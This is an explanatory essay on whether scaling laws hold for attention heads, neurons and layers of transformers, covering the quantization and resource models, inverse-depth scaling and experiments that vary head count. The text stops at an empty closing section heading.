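# Do scaling laws hold for attention heads and other individual model components?

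## What would a scaling law for an attention head say?

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that predicts a neural network's performance from its size, the amount of its training data or the computing power used to train it. The best-known scaling laws concern language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every possible next token. A language model's loss measures its error, and is low when the model gave the actual next token a high probability. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) describes a test loss that falls predictably as data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) increase over many orders of magnitude.

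That loss describes the model as a whole. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer language models study individual components: attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and the neurons of the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Most of their detailed findings come from small models. If components followed their own scaling laws, findings about heads in a small model could yield quantitative predictions about a model far too large to analyze by hand. But researchers can't test for such a law until they decide what it would describe, which is hard to do for a head.

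### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at a token's position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer contains an attention block with several heads and an MLP block, and both add their results to the stream. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) gives the update at layer l, with H heads, as

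r(l) = r(l−1) + a(l,1) + a(l,2) + … + a(l,H) + m(l)

where a(l,h) is the contribution of head h and m(l) that of the MLP. Because the update is a plain sum, each head has a term of its own, which a researcher can inspect or delete. It also follows that the order of the heads within a layer has no effect on anything.

A head computes three short vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key is a score for how much the later token should read from the earlier one. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the weights form the head's attention pattern. In the formula that *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses, with the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the head computes

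softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the head dimension, the length of the query and key vectors (value vectors normally have the same length). The result for each token is a weighted average of value vectors, which an output matrix maps to the width of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head reads is separable from what it copies from there. They put typical head dimensions at 64 or 128, while the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The head count is the number of heads per layer, so the total number of heads is the head count times the number of layers.

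*Assign and Add* (2026) describes the MLP block as working on each token position independently and non-linearly. The block expands the stream vector into a longer hidden vector, applies a non-linear function to each coordinate and projects the result back. Each coordinate of the hidden vector is an MLP neuron. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a model with 36 layers, 40 heads per layer and a stream of 5,120 dimensions would have 1,440 heads and about 737,000 neurons. The dimensions of the stream are poor candidates for components because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole stream and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

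Researchers measure what a component contributes by ablating it, which means removing or overwriting its output, and checking how much worse the model performs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 50,000 head ablations in a study of 34 transformers. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". It is part of a circuit, a group of components that together carry out an identified task, made up of two heads in different layers. The first head copies information about the previous token into each position, and the induction head uses that information to find the token to promote.

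All of this structure develops from a random start, set by the training run's seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten runs with different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and warn that conclusions from a single run may mislead. Average accuracy was steady across seeds, and only two of the fifty runs stood out, both at the largest size and both with spikes in their training loss. Individual answers varied more. On two science question sets, agreement between the first run and runs with other seeds settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An aggregate measure can therefore be stable while the details beneath it differ from run to run, and individual heads may differ in the same way.

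### The law for the whole model

With the amount of data constant, the loss law has the form

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters. E is the part of the loss that no increase in N removes, A sets the scale, and α, the exponent, sets how fast the rest shrinks. Move E to the other side and take logarithms, and the formula becomes log(L − E) = log A − α·log N. On log-log axes, then, the loss in excess of E lies on a straight line with slope −α. If α is 0.5, a model with a hundred times the parameters has a tenth of the excess.

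The raw loss does not lie on a straight line. If, for example, E is 1.7 and the excess falls from 1.0 to 0.1 over a hundredfold increase in size, the raw loss falls from 2.7 to 1.8. A straight line through those two points would give an exponent of about 0.09, when the true one is 0.5. Over the next hundredfold increase, the apparent exponent would drop to about 0.01. Barkeshli and colleagues find that fits without E can easily understate real exponents by more than a factor of two.

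A quantity that rises or falls with model size shows a trend, but a scaling law has to meet stricter requirements. Its functional form should fit better than some alternative. Barkeshli and colleagues compared their power laws with exponential curves and, for loss against model size, the power laws had squared errors 5 to 100 times smaller in every case but one. The fit should also cover a wide range of sizes, since almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short range. Finally, the law has to predict results at sizes left out of the fit, because the purpose of a scaling law is to extrapolate. The formula above has three free constants, so it can usually pass exactly through three measurements, and a good fit to three models is no evidence for it. Many claims about components are based on not many more than three models.

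The loss law treats the number of attention heads as a nuisance variable. Each value of L is supposed to be the best loss over a sweep of training settings such as learning rate and batch size, but some studies hold architectural details, including the number of heads, constant, and others ignore them.

### Head 3 of layer 5

The parameter count N means the same thing in models of any size, but "head 3 of layer 5" does not. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a suite of open models for studies of this kind. The 70-million-parameter model has 6 layers of 8 heads and the 12-billion-parameter model has 36 layers of 40, so layer 5 is close to the output in the first and close to the input in the second. The order of heads within a layer is also arbitrary. Even if the same model is trained again, the same behaviour may appear in a different slot, so researchers have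 to match heads across training runs by what they do. The importance of "head 3 of layer 5" is therefore not a single quantity that can be plotted against model size.

There is one narrow exception. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) study how to grow a larger model from a trained smaller one. One method they test widens the model by copying whole heads. Each copy keeps the original's query, key and value weights, but its output weights are divided by the number of copies, so that together the copies add what the original added. Immediately after copying, every head in the larger model can be traced to a head in the smaller one. Further training can then make the copies diverge, and Mallik and colleagues say this kind of growth is largely absent from production training.

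A head also keeps its identity during training, since the head at step 10,000 of a run is still there at step 100,000. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) propose a scaling law in training time. They argue from toy models that wherever a softmax has to learn a sharply peaked distribution, its input scores (logits) can grow as a power of training time with exponent 1/3. They take the growth of logits in large language models as a sign that attention heads are the likely bottleneck in training. This is a candidate for a component law, but an exponent in training time does not predict the same property's value in a model ten times larger.

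### What a law could describe instead

Since no head persists from one size to the next, a component law over model size has to describe something that does.

The simplest scaling law for heads would predict a model's loss from its number of heads. This treats heads as a resource, like parameters, so we don't need to know what any head does, but we do need to decide what else to hold constant. In the usual design, the heads in a layer divide the model's width, so doubling the number of heads at constant width halves the head dimension, and any change in the loss could come from either. If we hold the head dimension constant instead, adding heads makes the model wider and gives it more parameters, which we would expect to lower the loss on its own.

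One can also count components of a given type, such as induction heads. Olsson and colleagues define these by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend back to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. This definition doesn't depend on a head's layer or slot, so it applies to models of any depth. The number of such heads can rise with model size while their share falls. If a model with 48 heads had 6 of a type and one with 384 had 24, the number would have quadrupled while the share fell from one in eight to one in sixteen.

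Finally, a law could describe a property that every component has to some degree, such as how sharply a head attends, how much the loss rises when a researcher ablates the component, or how coherent the inputs that activate a neuron are. Each model then has a distribution of values, but the formula takes one number per model, so researchers have to choose a summary, such as the mean, the median or the value for the best component. That choice alone can produce an apparent scaling law where none exists.

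### The best of more heads

Suppose that each head's score on some test is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1, in models of every size. The probability that all n heads score below x is xⁿ, so the expected highest score is n/(n+1), which is 0.96 with 24 heads and 0.997 with 384. The expected highest score is greater in the larger model only because it has more heads, since each head's score has the same distribution in both models.

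The pattern is even more misleading on log-log axes. The gap between the expected best score and a perfect 1 is 1/(n+1), which for more than a handful of heads is very nearly a straight line with slope −1. A researcher who plotted this gap for each model's best head against the model's total number of heads would find a clean power law that extrapolated well to larger models. The power law would result from taking the maximum over more heads, not from any property of transformers.

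The size of the effect depends on the distribution. If scores followed a bell curve, which has no ceiling, the best head's expected score would rise from just under 2 standard deviations above the mean with 24 heads to just under 3 with 384. Counts above a threshold have the same defect. With uniform scores and a cutoff of 0.9, an average of 2.4 heads would pass out of 24, and about 38 out of 384, even though the mean score remains 0.5 and the share that passes remains a tenth.

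Real heads are not independent draws, since they train together and can divide work between them, so this calculation is only a baseline for what to expect if nothing changed. A simple check is to repeatedly draw 24 heads at random from the larger model and compare the best of each draw with the smaller model's best. Means and shares can also be misleading. If a larger model kept all the useful heads of a smaller one and added many idle ones, the mean would fall even though no useful heads were lost.

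### Six things that move at once

A "larger" model may differ from the previous one in a typical series in its parameter count, the width of its stream, its depth (number of layers), its head count, its head dimension and its number of training tokens. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) gives a reason to track these changes separately. Width adds capacity within each layer, depth adds successive steps of processing, and the two can lower the loss through different mechanisms. In the Pythia suite, several of these properties change at once. The totals in this table are layers times heads per layer, and the head dimension is width divided by heads per layer.

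| Pythia model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Total heads | Head dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 48 | 64 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 144 | 64 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 384 | 64 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 128 | 256 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 384 | 128 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 1,024 | 80 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 1,024 | 128 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 1,440 | 128 |

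The total number of heads does not rise steadily with model size. It falls by two thirds between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, while the head dimension quadruples, and then returns to 384. A plot of any head property against parameter count therefore has a built-in kink at 1 billion. If head scores were uniformly random, the expected best score would also dip there, from 0.997 to 0.992. Biderman and colleagues trained every model on about 300 billion tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter drops from more than 4,000 in the smallest model to 25 in the largest. The cleanest comparisons in the suite are 410M with 1.4B and 2.8B with 6.9B, because each pair shares both depth and head count, but width and head dimension still grow together within each pair.

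Mallik and colleagues trained a more uniform series, ranging from 14 million parameters with 2 heads per layer to 1.2 billion with 48. Every model has 8 layers and a head dimension of 64, so neither depth nor head dimension can explain differences between them. However, width and head count always rise together, since each new head adds 64 dimensions, and the training tokens rise in proportion to the parameters. The largest model has 384 heads in total, as do Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B, so a plot against total head count would put all three at the same horizontal position. Yet Pythia 410M has about a third of the parameters of the other two, and Mallik's model has a third of the layers of the Pythia models.

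## Does a smooth law for a whole model imply laws for its parts?

A smooth law for a whole model does not imply laws for its parts. A model's loss is an average over a very large number of predictions, and an average can follow a power law even when none of the individual terms do.

Suppose that each prediction a language model makes requires exactly one skill. Half of all predictions require skill 1, a sixth require skill 2, a twelfth require skill 3 and, in general, a fraction 1/(k(k+1)) require skill k. The loss on a prediction is 0 if the model has the required skill and 1 if it doesn't. A model with n million parameters has only the first n skills, so its overall loss is the fraction of predictions that require a skill beyond the nth. Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), most terms cancel when we add up the fractions for those skills, and the overall loss is 1/(n+1).

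| Parameters | Loss on skill 5 | Loss on skill 50 | Loss on skill 500 | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 99 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 999 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

The overall loss is a power law with exponent 1, but no power law fits the loss on skill 50, which is 1 in every model below 50 million parameters and 0 in every model above.

Suppose instead that every model has every skill to some degree, and a model with n million parameters has a loss of 1/(n+1) on each of them. The average in the last column of the table is still 1/(n+1), but now every other column is a power law too. So we can't infer which kind of parts a model has from its overall loss curve, however precisely we measure the curve.

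A skill may need several heads, each of which may also serve other skills, so a theory about skills makes predictions about heads only if we add an assumption about how heads implement skills.

### Skills that a model has or lacks

The step-function example simplifies a theory from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposes that predicting text breaks down into discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. In this theory, models learn the most useful quanta first, so a larger model has all the quanta of a smaller one, plus more. How often a quantum is needed to predict text falls as a power of its rank in that order.

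In their version, quantum k helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α can be any positive number (in the example above it is effectively 1). Learning a quantum lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. The fractions for all quanta beyond the nth add up to roughly a constant times n^(−α), so a model with n quanta has the loss

L(n) ≈ a + c·(b − a)·n^(−α)

If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss follows the usual law with a in place of E. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a fixed number of examples of a quantum to learn it. The number of quanta it can learn from D examples then grows as D^(1/(α+1)), which gives the loss an exponent of α/(α+1). They get the same exponent for training steps if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

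They first tested this on an artificial task built to have the structure the theory assumes. It had 500 subtasks, each asking whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd or even, and the frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. As the networks grew from 10 to 500 hidden neurons, the overall loss fell roughly as the theory predicts, while the loss on individual subtasks dropped abruptly. The results were noisier when they varied network size than when they varied the amount of data. They suggest this may be because a network's initial weights influence which quanta it learns.

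The Pythia models fit the theory less neatly. On most tokens Michaud and colleagues looked at, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They attribute this to most tokens depending on several quanta. They may be right, but this explanation makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small steps can approximate any smooth decline. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation and that, with one run per size, some of the abrupt drops could be noise.

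They also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those with similar gradients, meaning that training on them would change the parameters in similar ways. Many groups were coherent, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The loss of the Pythia models gave α = 0.083, so they expected a log-log plot of group size against rank to have a slope of −1.08. They measured −1.24 and estimated an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. The measurement is therefore compatible with any α from about 0.04 to 0.44, so this is a very weak test of the theory.

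If a group of heads implements quantum k, the theory predicts that the group is missing from models below some size and present in unchanged form in all larger ones. Induction heads, whose abrupt appearance during training helped to inspire the theory, are an obvious candidate. This gives a regular law for the model size at which parts appear. With α = 0.083, a quantum needed a tenth as often in text should first appear in a model about 8 times as large. The total number of quanta follows a simpler law, growing in proportion to the number of parameters.

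Later work has challenged several of these assumptions. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes. Neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.0 in model size and 0.75 in data. If quanta had equal frequencies, the quantization model would predict a straight-line decline instead, so something else can produce power laws. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the quantization model and suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, not strictly one after another. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. In that paper's alternative, the Domino model, the time needed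 to reach the nth skill grows only in proportion to n under adaptive optimizers (training methods that rescale each parameter's updates), which makes the two exponents equal.

### Neurons shared out in fixed proportions

The second version of the example, where every skill improves smoothly, has a theory of its own. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, treat neurons as a resource that subtasks compete for. They assume that the loss on a subtask is inversely proportional to the number of neurons allocated to it, that each subtask's share of the neurons stays constant as the network widens, and that the losses on the subtasks add up. If subtask i gets a share f_i of n neurons, the total loss is

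L = c₁/(f₁·n) + c₂/(f₂·n) + …

and since every term is proportional to 1/n, so is the sum. Suppose one subtask has 30 neurons and another has 10. In a network ten times as wide they would have 300 and 100, and the loss on each would be a tenth of what it was.

We would expect a network that allocates its neurons optimally to give each subtask the same share of them at any size. For two subtasks with losses a/n₁ and b/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of neurons assigned to each, the total loss is lowest when n₁ and n₂ are in the ratio √a to √b, regardless of how many neurons the network has.

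The evidence comes from very small problems. Song and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to compute x², with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. As they increased the importance of the task relative to the penalty, more neurons stayed active, and over 16 seeds per setting the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of active neurons. When they gave the network two such tasks, the ratio between the numbers of neurons serving each task stayed constant, except when one task had only a handful. Because the network always had 1,000 neurons and only the number in use grew, these results are only indirect evidence that each task's share of neurons stays constant in wider networks. The toy networks also kept the two tasks apart, with no neuron serving both, whereas neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to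 several unrelated features.

Song and colleagues convert neurons to parameters by assuming that the number of neurons available to a subtask and the model's depth both grow in proportion to the model's width. The parameter count is then proportional to width² × depth, or n³, and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent for the Chinchilla models, language models from 2022 that researchers often use as a reference for scaling laws, is 0.34. Song and colleagues say that the agreement could be coincidence. The comparison used no measurements from inside a language model, so it isn't evidence about language models' neurons either way.

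In this theory the group of neurons that serves a subtask follows a law, but each neuron matters less as the group grows. If the loss with n neurons is c/n and removing one raises it to c/(n−1), the increase is about c/n². Ten times as many neurons would make each one about a hundredth as important. (This assumes that the remaining neurons do as well as a network trained without the missing one, and a real ablation could easily do more harm.) In the quantization model, by contrast, removing the machinery for quantum k raises the loss on the predictions that use it by b − a, and this increase is the same in every model that has the quantum. Two theories that predict the same loss for the whole model can therefore predict very different effects from ablating part of it.

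### Heads that sharpen during training

Both theories above concern skills or groups of neurons. The one-third law that Liu and colleagues propose applies to an individual head, but its variable is training time.

The derivation is short. Let β be the standard deviation of the logits that go into a softmax. When β is large, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest score. Take a head that ought to concentrate on a single token and already ranks the tokens correctly, so that all it has left to learn is a larger β. It now makes appreciable errors only when the two highest scores are nearly tied, and the larger β is, the closer the tie has to be. If the data are varied enough for near-ties to keep turning up, the fraction of inputs with such a tie is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss. Training changes β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which gives

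dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ τ^(1/3) and loss ∝ τ^(−1/3)

where τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. A head in this regime needs eight times as much training to double its β.

The law holds only while β is large but still far below its target. As β nears the target, the remaining loss should decay exponentially. The law also ignores the noise in training. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is proportional to 1/β for nearly any measure of loss with bounded gradients, so a softmax in the middle of a model should produce the same exponent as the one at the output.

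Here the whole model and its parts follow power laws with the same exponent. If many heads each contribute a constant times τ^(−1/3), their sum is also proportional to τ^(−1/3). This holds only if the heads share an exponent, because a sum of power laws with different exponents is not itself a power law.

In Pythia 12B, Liu and colleagues found that heads in the later layers had sharply peaked attention patterns and that near-ties occurred. Late in training, the logits of some heads grew roughly as τ^(1/3), while those of the output softmax did not. The OLMo 2 models, another open family, behaved the same way. Some of the same researchers had earlier pointed to the output softmax as the bottleneck, so Liu and colleagues also trained a copy of Pythia 160M to reproduce the logits of a trained one, which removes the output softmax from the loss. The copy's output logits stopped growing, but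 some of its heads kept sharpening, and the tail of the loss still fell with an exponent near 1/3.

This is good evidence that the output softmax is not the only bottleneck. It is weaker evidence that the heads are responsible, since some other slow process might drive both the head logits and the loss. A more direct test would be to scale up the logits of those heads by hand and see if the loss falls. "Some heads" also doesn't specify how many heads follow the law, which matters a lot if we want a law for heads in general.

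Model size made little difference to the part of the loss that this law describes. When Liu and colleagues subtracted the loss that training can't remove, the curves for Pythia models of different sizes overlapped.

From the Chinchilla size exponent of 0.34, the quantization model also predicts a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25. Liu and colleagues cite measured values between 0.28 and 0.37 for the same models, which fit an exponent of 1/3 better than one of 0.25.

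### Layers that average out their errors

Depth needs a law of its own. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, replace the single term for model size with one for width w and one for depth d:

L = E + A/w^p + B/d^q + C/D^r

They fitted this formula to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models and obtained p = 0.98 ± 0.08, q = 1.2 ± 0.3 and r = 0.30 ± 0.01. The fit is close, with an average error of 0.4%, but the formula has seven free constants and the depth exponent is only loosely determined. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that the formula it extends, the usual one that adds separate terms for parameters and data, often fits worse than other methods.

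Taken at face value, the width exponent agrees with the resource model, where the loss falls as one over the number of neurons, but the depth term does not. Song and colleagues conjecture that current models are past a critical depth, beyond which more layers don't help, whereas in the fit they do. If the conjecture is right, widening alone would give an exponent of 1/2 in the number of parameters, N. If width and depth grow together, both terms in the fit fall as N^(−1/3), which is the same exponent Song and colleagues get, but with a different account of what the layers do. This 1/3 is unrelated to the 1/3 in training time.

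There are three possible explanations for why the loss would fall in inverse proportion to depth. Layers might build on each other, with later ones computing things that earlier ones can't. They might take small steps along a smooth path, so that more layers give a finer approximation. Or they might all make roughly the same correction, each with its own error, and the errors partly average out. Liu and colleagues tested these explanations by measuring how far each layer of the Pythia models turns the residual stream vector. In Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned it by nearly a right angle, and the middle layers turned it by small and similar angles. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens, and most of the exceptions seemed to be the first tokens of documents. In deeper models, the average turn in the middle layers was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. This is evidence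 against layers building on each other, at least in the middle of the model. Successive updates were also only weakly correlated, which is evidence against a smooth path. Averaging is therefore the most likely explanation, although toy networks that approximate a smooth path can also show inverse-depth scaling if training stops early.

The averaging account has simple mathematics. Suppose a model averages the predictions of d layers. Let S be the average squared error of one layer's prediction, and let X be the average product of the errors of two different layers, which measures how much of their error they share. The squared error of the average is exactly

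X + (S − X)/d

With S = 1 and X = 0.2, the error is 1 for one layer, 0.4 for four and 0.25 for sixteen, and it approaches 0.2 as layers are added. Each layer's average squared error stays at 1 throughout. So a whole model can follow a power law in a third way, without any change in its parts.

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* derives this decomposition for a toy transformer whose task resembles the second half of what an induction head does. The model must find the tokens in its context that best match a query and copy their labels. When the correct answer was the average of the two best matches' labels, softmax attention gave depth exponents close to 1 for every data distribution in the study. Without the softmax, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers.

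On an easier version of the task, with a single label to copy, models without softmax needed only a few layers to learn strong patterns in the data but many more to learn weak ones, roughly as the quantization model predicts. One softmax layer was enough to solve this version, and on the harder task softmax models improved on strong and weak patterns in parallel. Whether a model acquires its abilities in sequence may therefore depend on its architecture as well as on the data. The paper covers only toy tasks and leaves out MLP blocks, so the mechanism may not be the main one in real language models.

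*Diversity of Transformer Layers* (Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity with the terms rearranged, though it seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that extra layers help only if they behave differently from the others. It writes the squared error of a model's logits as the average error of its layers minus the diversity of the layers' outputs, where diversity equals (1 − 1/d)(S − X). The two conclusions are compatible because layers can have similar jobs and still make different errors, and only the differences cancel. Kamigaito and colleagues also show that, under an independence assumption, each added layer brings a smaller gain than the one before. These diminishing returns are consistent with scaling laws, as they say, but also with many curves that aren't power laws.

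Under the averaging account, an individual layer stays equally good as models get deeper, but removing it matters less. Removing one of d layers and averaging the rest raises the error by (S − X)/(d(d−1)). With the numbers above, that is 0.067 in a model with 4 layers and 0.0033 in one with 16. The same formula would apply to heads within a layer if they all estimated the same quantity with partly independent errors. We can't test this in the toy transformer, because it has only one head per layer.

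## How does a model's loss change with its number of heads?

The effect of adding heads depends on whether each head stays the same size. If it does, the model also gains parameters and needs more computation, and its loss keeps falling, though by less with each doubling of the number of heads. If the total width of the heads is fixed, each head shrinks as their number grows, and the loss falls at first and then rises.

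### Adding heads of constant size

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, don't make the heads divide the model's width between them, so they can add heads of dimension 64 without changing the width. They trained models of 3 million to 1.2 billion parameters on the design of Llama 3, Meta's open model family, and fitted the loss as a function of the number of heads per layer, n:

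L(n) = a·n^b + c

This formula has the same form as the loss law for whole models, with the number of heads, n, in place of the number of parameters. The exponent b is negative, and c is the floor that the loss approaches as n grows. The table gives the constants for three models, followed by the drop in loss that each formula implies for every doubling of n.

| | 470M | 680M | 1.2B |
|---|---|---|---|
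| a | 0.579 | 0.398 | 0.301 |
| b | −0.124 | −0.177 | −0.227 |
| c | 2.473 | 2.583 | 2.622 |
| 1 to 2 heads | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 64 to 128 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.017 |

The fits have R² values above 0.999 up to 128 heads (1 is a perfect fit). Each doubling of the number of heads multiplies the part of the loss above c by 2^b, which is a 15% reduction in the 1.2B model. The seventh doubling therefore lowers the loss much less than the first, even though it adds 64 heads to every layer and the first adds only one.

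Adding heads makes the model larger. A head with its own keys and values adds four matrices to each layer, or about 14 million parameters over the 36 layers of the 1.2B model. Only the standard version, with 24 heads, has 1.2 billion parameters. By this count, the version with one head has about 0.9 billion and the version with 128 has about 2.7 billion. The formula predicts that the loss falls by 0.20 between the two, but we would expect tripling the parameters to lower the loss anyway. For models with Llama 3's usual arrangement of heads, Chen and colleagues give losses of 2.615 at 1 billion parameters and 2.448 at 3 billion, a drop of 0.17. In most of their experiments, they also used 20 training tokens per parameter. If they counted the new heads' parameters when they applied this rule, they also trained the models with more heads on more text.

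One comparison suggests that heads affect the loss beyond the parameters they add. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, known as a KV head. Adding query heads lowered the loss more than adding the same number of KV heads, although both add the same number of parameters. However, only the extra query heads increase the number of attention patterns to compute.

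Designers can also use fewer heads without raising the loss by making the model larger. For a context of 128,000 tokens, Chen and colleagues calculate that a 1.8B model with 8 query heads and one KV head reaches the same loss as a 1.2B model with 32 query heads and 8 KV heads, while using about half the memory and less than half the computation. When they trained both, the two models averaged 45.5% and 45.7% on a set of common-sense tasks.

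### A close fit with uncertain constants

The floors in the table rise with model size. Taken literally, this means the 470M model would reach a lower loss than the 1.2B model if both had enough heads. Chen and colleagues put the crossing at around 8,000 heads per layer and say it is likely incorrect, because the larger model always has more parameters. They expect the fitted curves to stop holding before that point. They also say the two models would be nearly the same size with that many heads, but their own parameter formula gives the larger one about 1.8 times as many parameters. The crossing matters little in practice, since nearly all open models have fewer than 128 heads per layer. But if c is wrong, b is probably wrong too, because the two are fitted together.

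Their appendix has a second fit for the 470M model, at the same training context of about 1,000 tokens:

L(n) = 1.513·n^(−0.039) + 1.53

The second fit's exponent is a third as large as the first's, and its floor is almost 1 lower. Yet the two curves differ by at most 0.01 between 1 and 128 heads. If the measured losses at 1, 2, 4, ..., 128 heads lay halfway between the curves, each curve would have an R² of about 0.999. A straight line against the logarithm of the number of heads, which isn't a power law and has no floor, also matches the second curve with an R² of 0.999.

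The two fits differ because Chen and colleagues made different assumptions about the floor. In the second, they fitted three context lengths together with a common floor. They argued that with infinitely many heads, the attention matrices would dominate the model and the loss would approach the entropy of language, the part of the loss that no model can remove. That argument would also require a common floor for all three model sizes, but the first set of fits doesn't have one.

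We can be fairly confident that the loss declines smoothly up to 128 heads, but much less confident about the exponent. The steeper exponents of the larger models don't show that those models make better use of extra heads, because a fit with a higher floor needs a steeper exponent to match the same losses. In the table, the 1.2B model gains the least from every doubling of heads.

Chen and colleagues say that experiments with few heads can predict the loss with more. They report how closely their curves fit the data, but no tests on head counts left out of the fit and no repeat runs with other seeds. They tuned the learning rate on models with the standard number of heads and kept it for all the others, which may have put unusual head counts at a disadvantage. When they held KV heads constant and varied only the query heads, the same formula fitted less well, though R² values were above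 0.97. They suggest that the smaller model they used for this test, with 150 million parameters, may be the reason.

### Sharing a fixed width

*SAS* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of heads in a 125M model from 1 to 96 while keeping the width at 768, so the head dimension fell from 768 to 8. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, fell from 6.08 with one head to 5.82 with the standard 12, then gradually rose. The drop from 1 to 12 heads corresponds to a reduction in loss of 0.044. Chen's first formula for the 470M model predicts a reduction of about 0.15 from 1 to 12 heads of constant size, though the models and data differ too much for a precise comparison.

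Zheng and colleagues don't report repeat runs for this sweep either, but elsewhere they trained the 12-head model with three seeds and got a mean perplexity of 5.86 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The difference between 1 and 12 heads is about six times that standard deviation, so it is probably real. It is harder to tell whether 12 heads are better than 8 or 16. A standard deviation of 0.04 in perplexity corresponds to about 0.007 in loss, which is nearly as large as the biggest gap between Chen's two curves. Noise of that size could change the fitted exponent a lot, even if the curve looked almost the same.

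A similar decline appears in BERT-Large, a 24-layer model pretrained to fill in missing words and then fine-tuned for other tasks. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, kept its width at 1,024 and its size at 336 million parameters, and its score on a question-answering benchmark fell from 90.89 with 8 heads to 90.61 with 16 and 90.45 with 32. When they trained models of width 512 with a constant head dimension of 128, the score rose from 89.60 with 8 heads to 90.95 with 32, but the number of parameters also rose, from 168 million to 319 million.

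To separate the two effects, Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran a language-modelling experiment in which they enlarged the MLP blocks of models with shrinking heads to match the parameter count of models with constant-size heads. Beyond 16 heads, the models with shrinking heads still got worse, while the others kept improving. This is good evidence that the decline is caused by the smaller head dimension rather than a lack of parameters.

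The best number of heads at a fixed width varies between architectures. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026), for example, a model with a width of 512 had a lower loss with 16 heads than with 4.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to add heads without shrinking them or adding many parameters. Their method, SAS, uses a small nonlinear network to compute extra queries, keys and values from the existing ones. Increasing the number of heads in a 125M-parameter model from 12 to 36 this way lowered its perplexity on a dataset of books from 22.96 to 22.14. This supports the idea that the number of attention patterns matters apart from the number of parameters. However, a training step with SAS took nearly twice as long as one with standard attention.

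### The low-rank bottleneck

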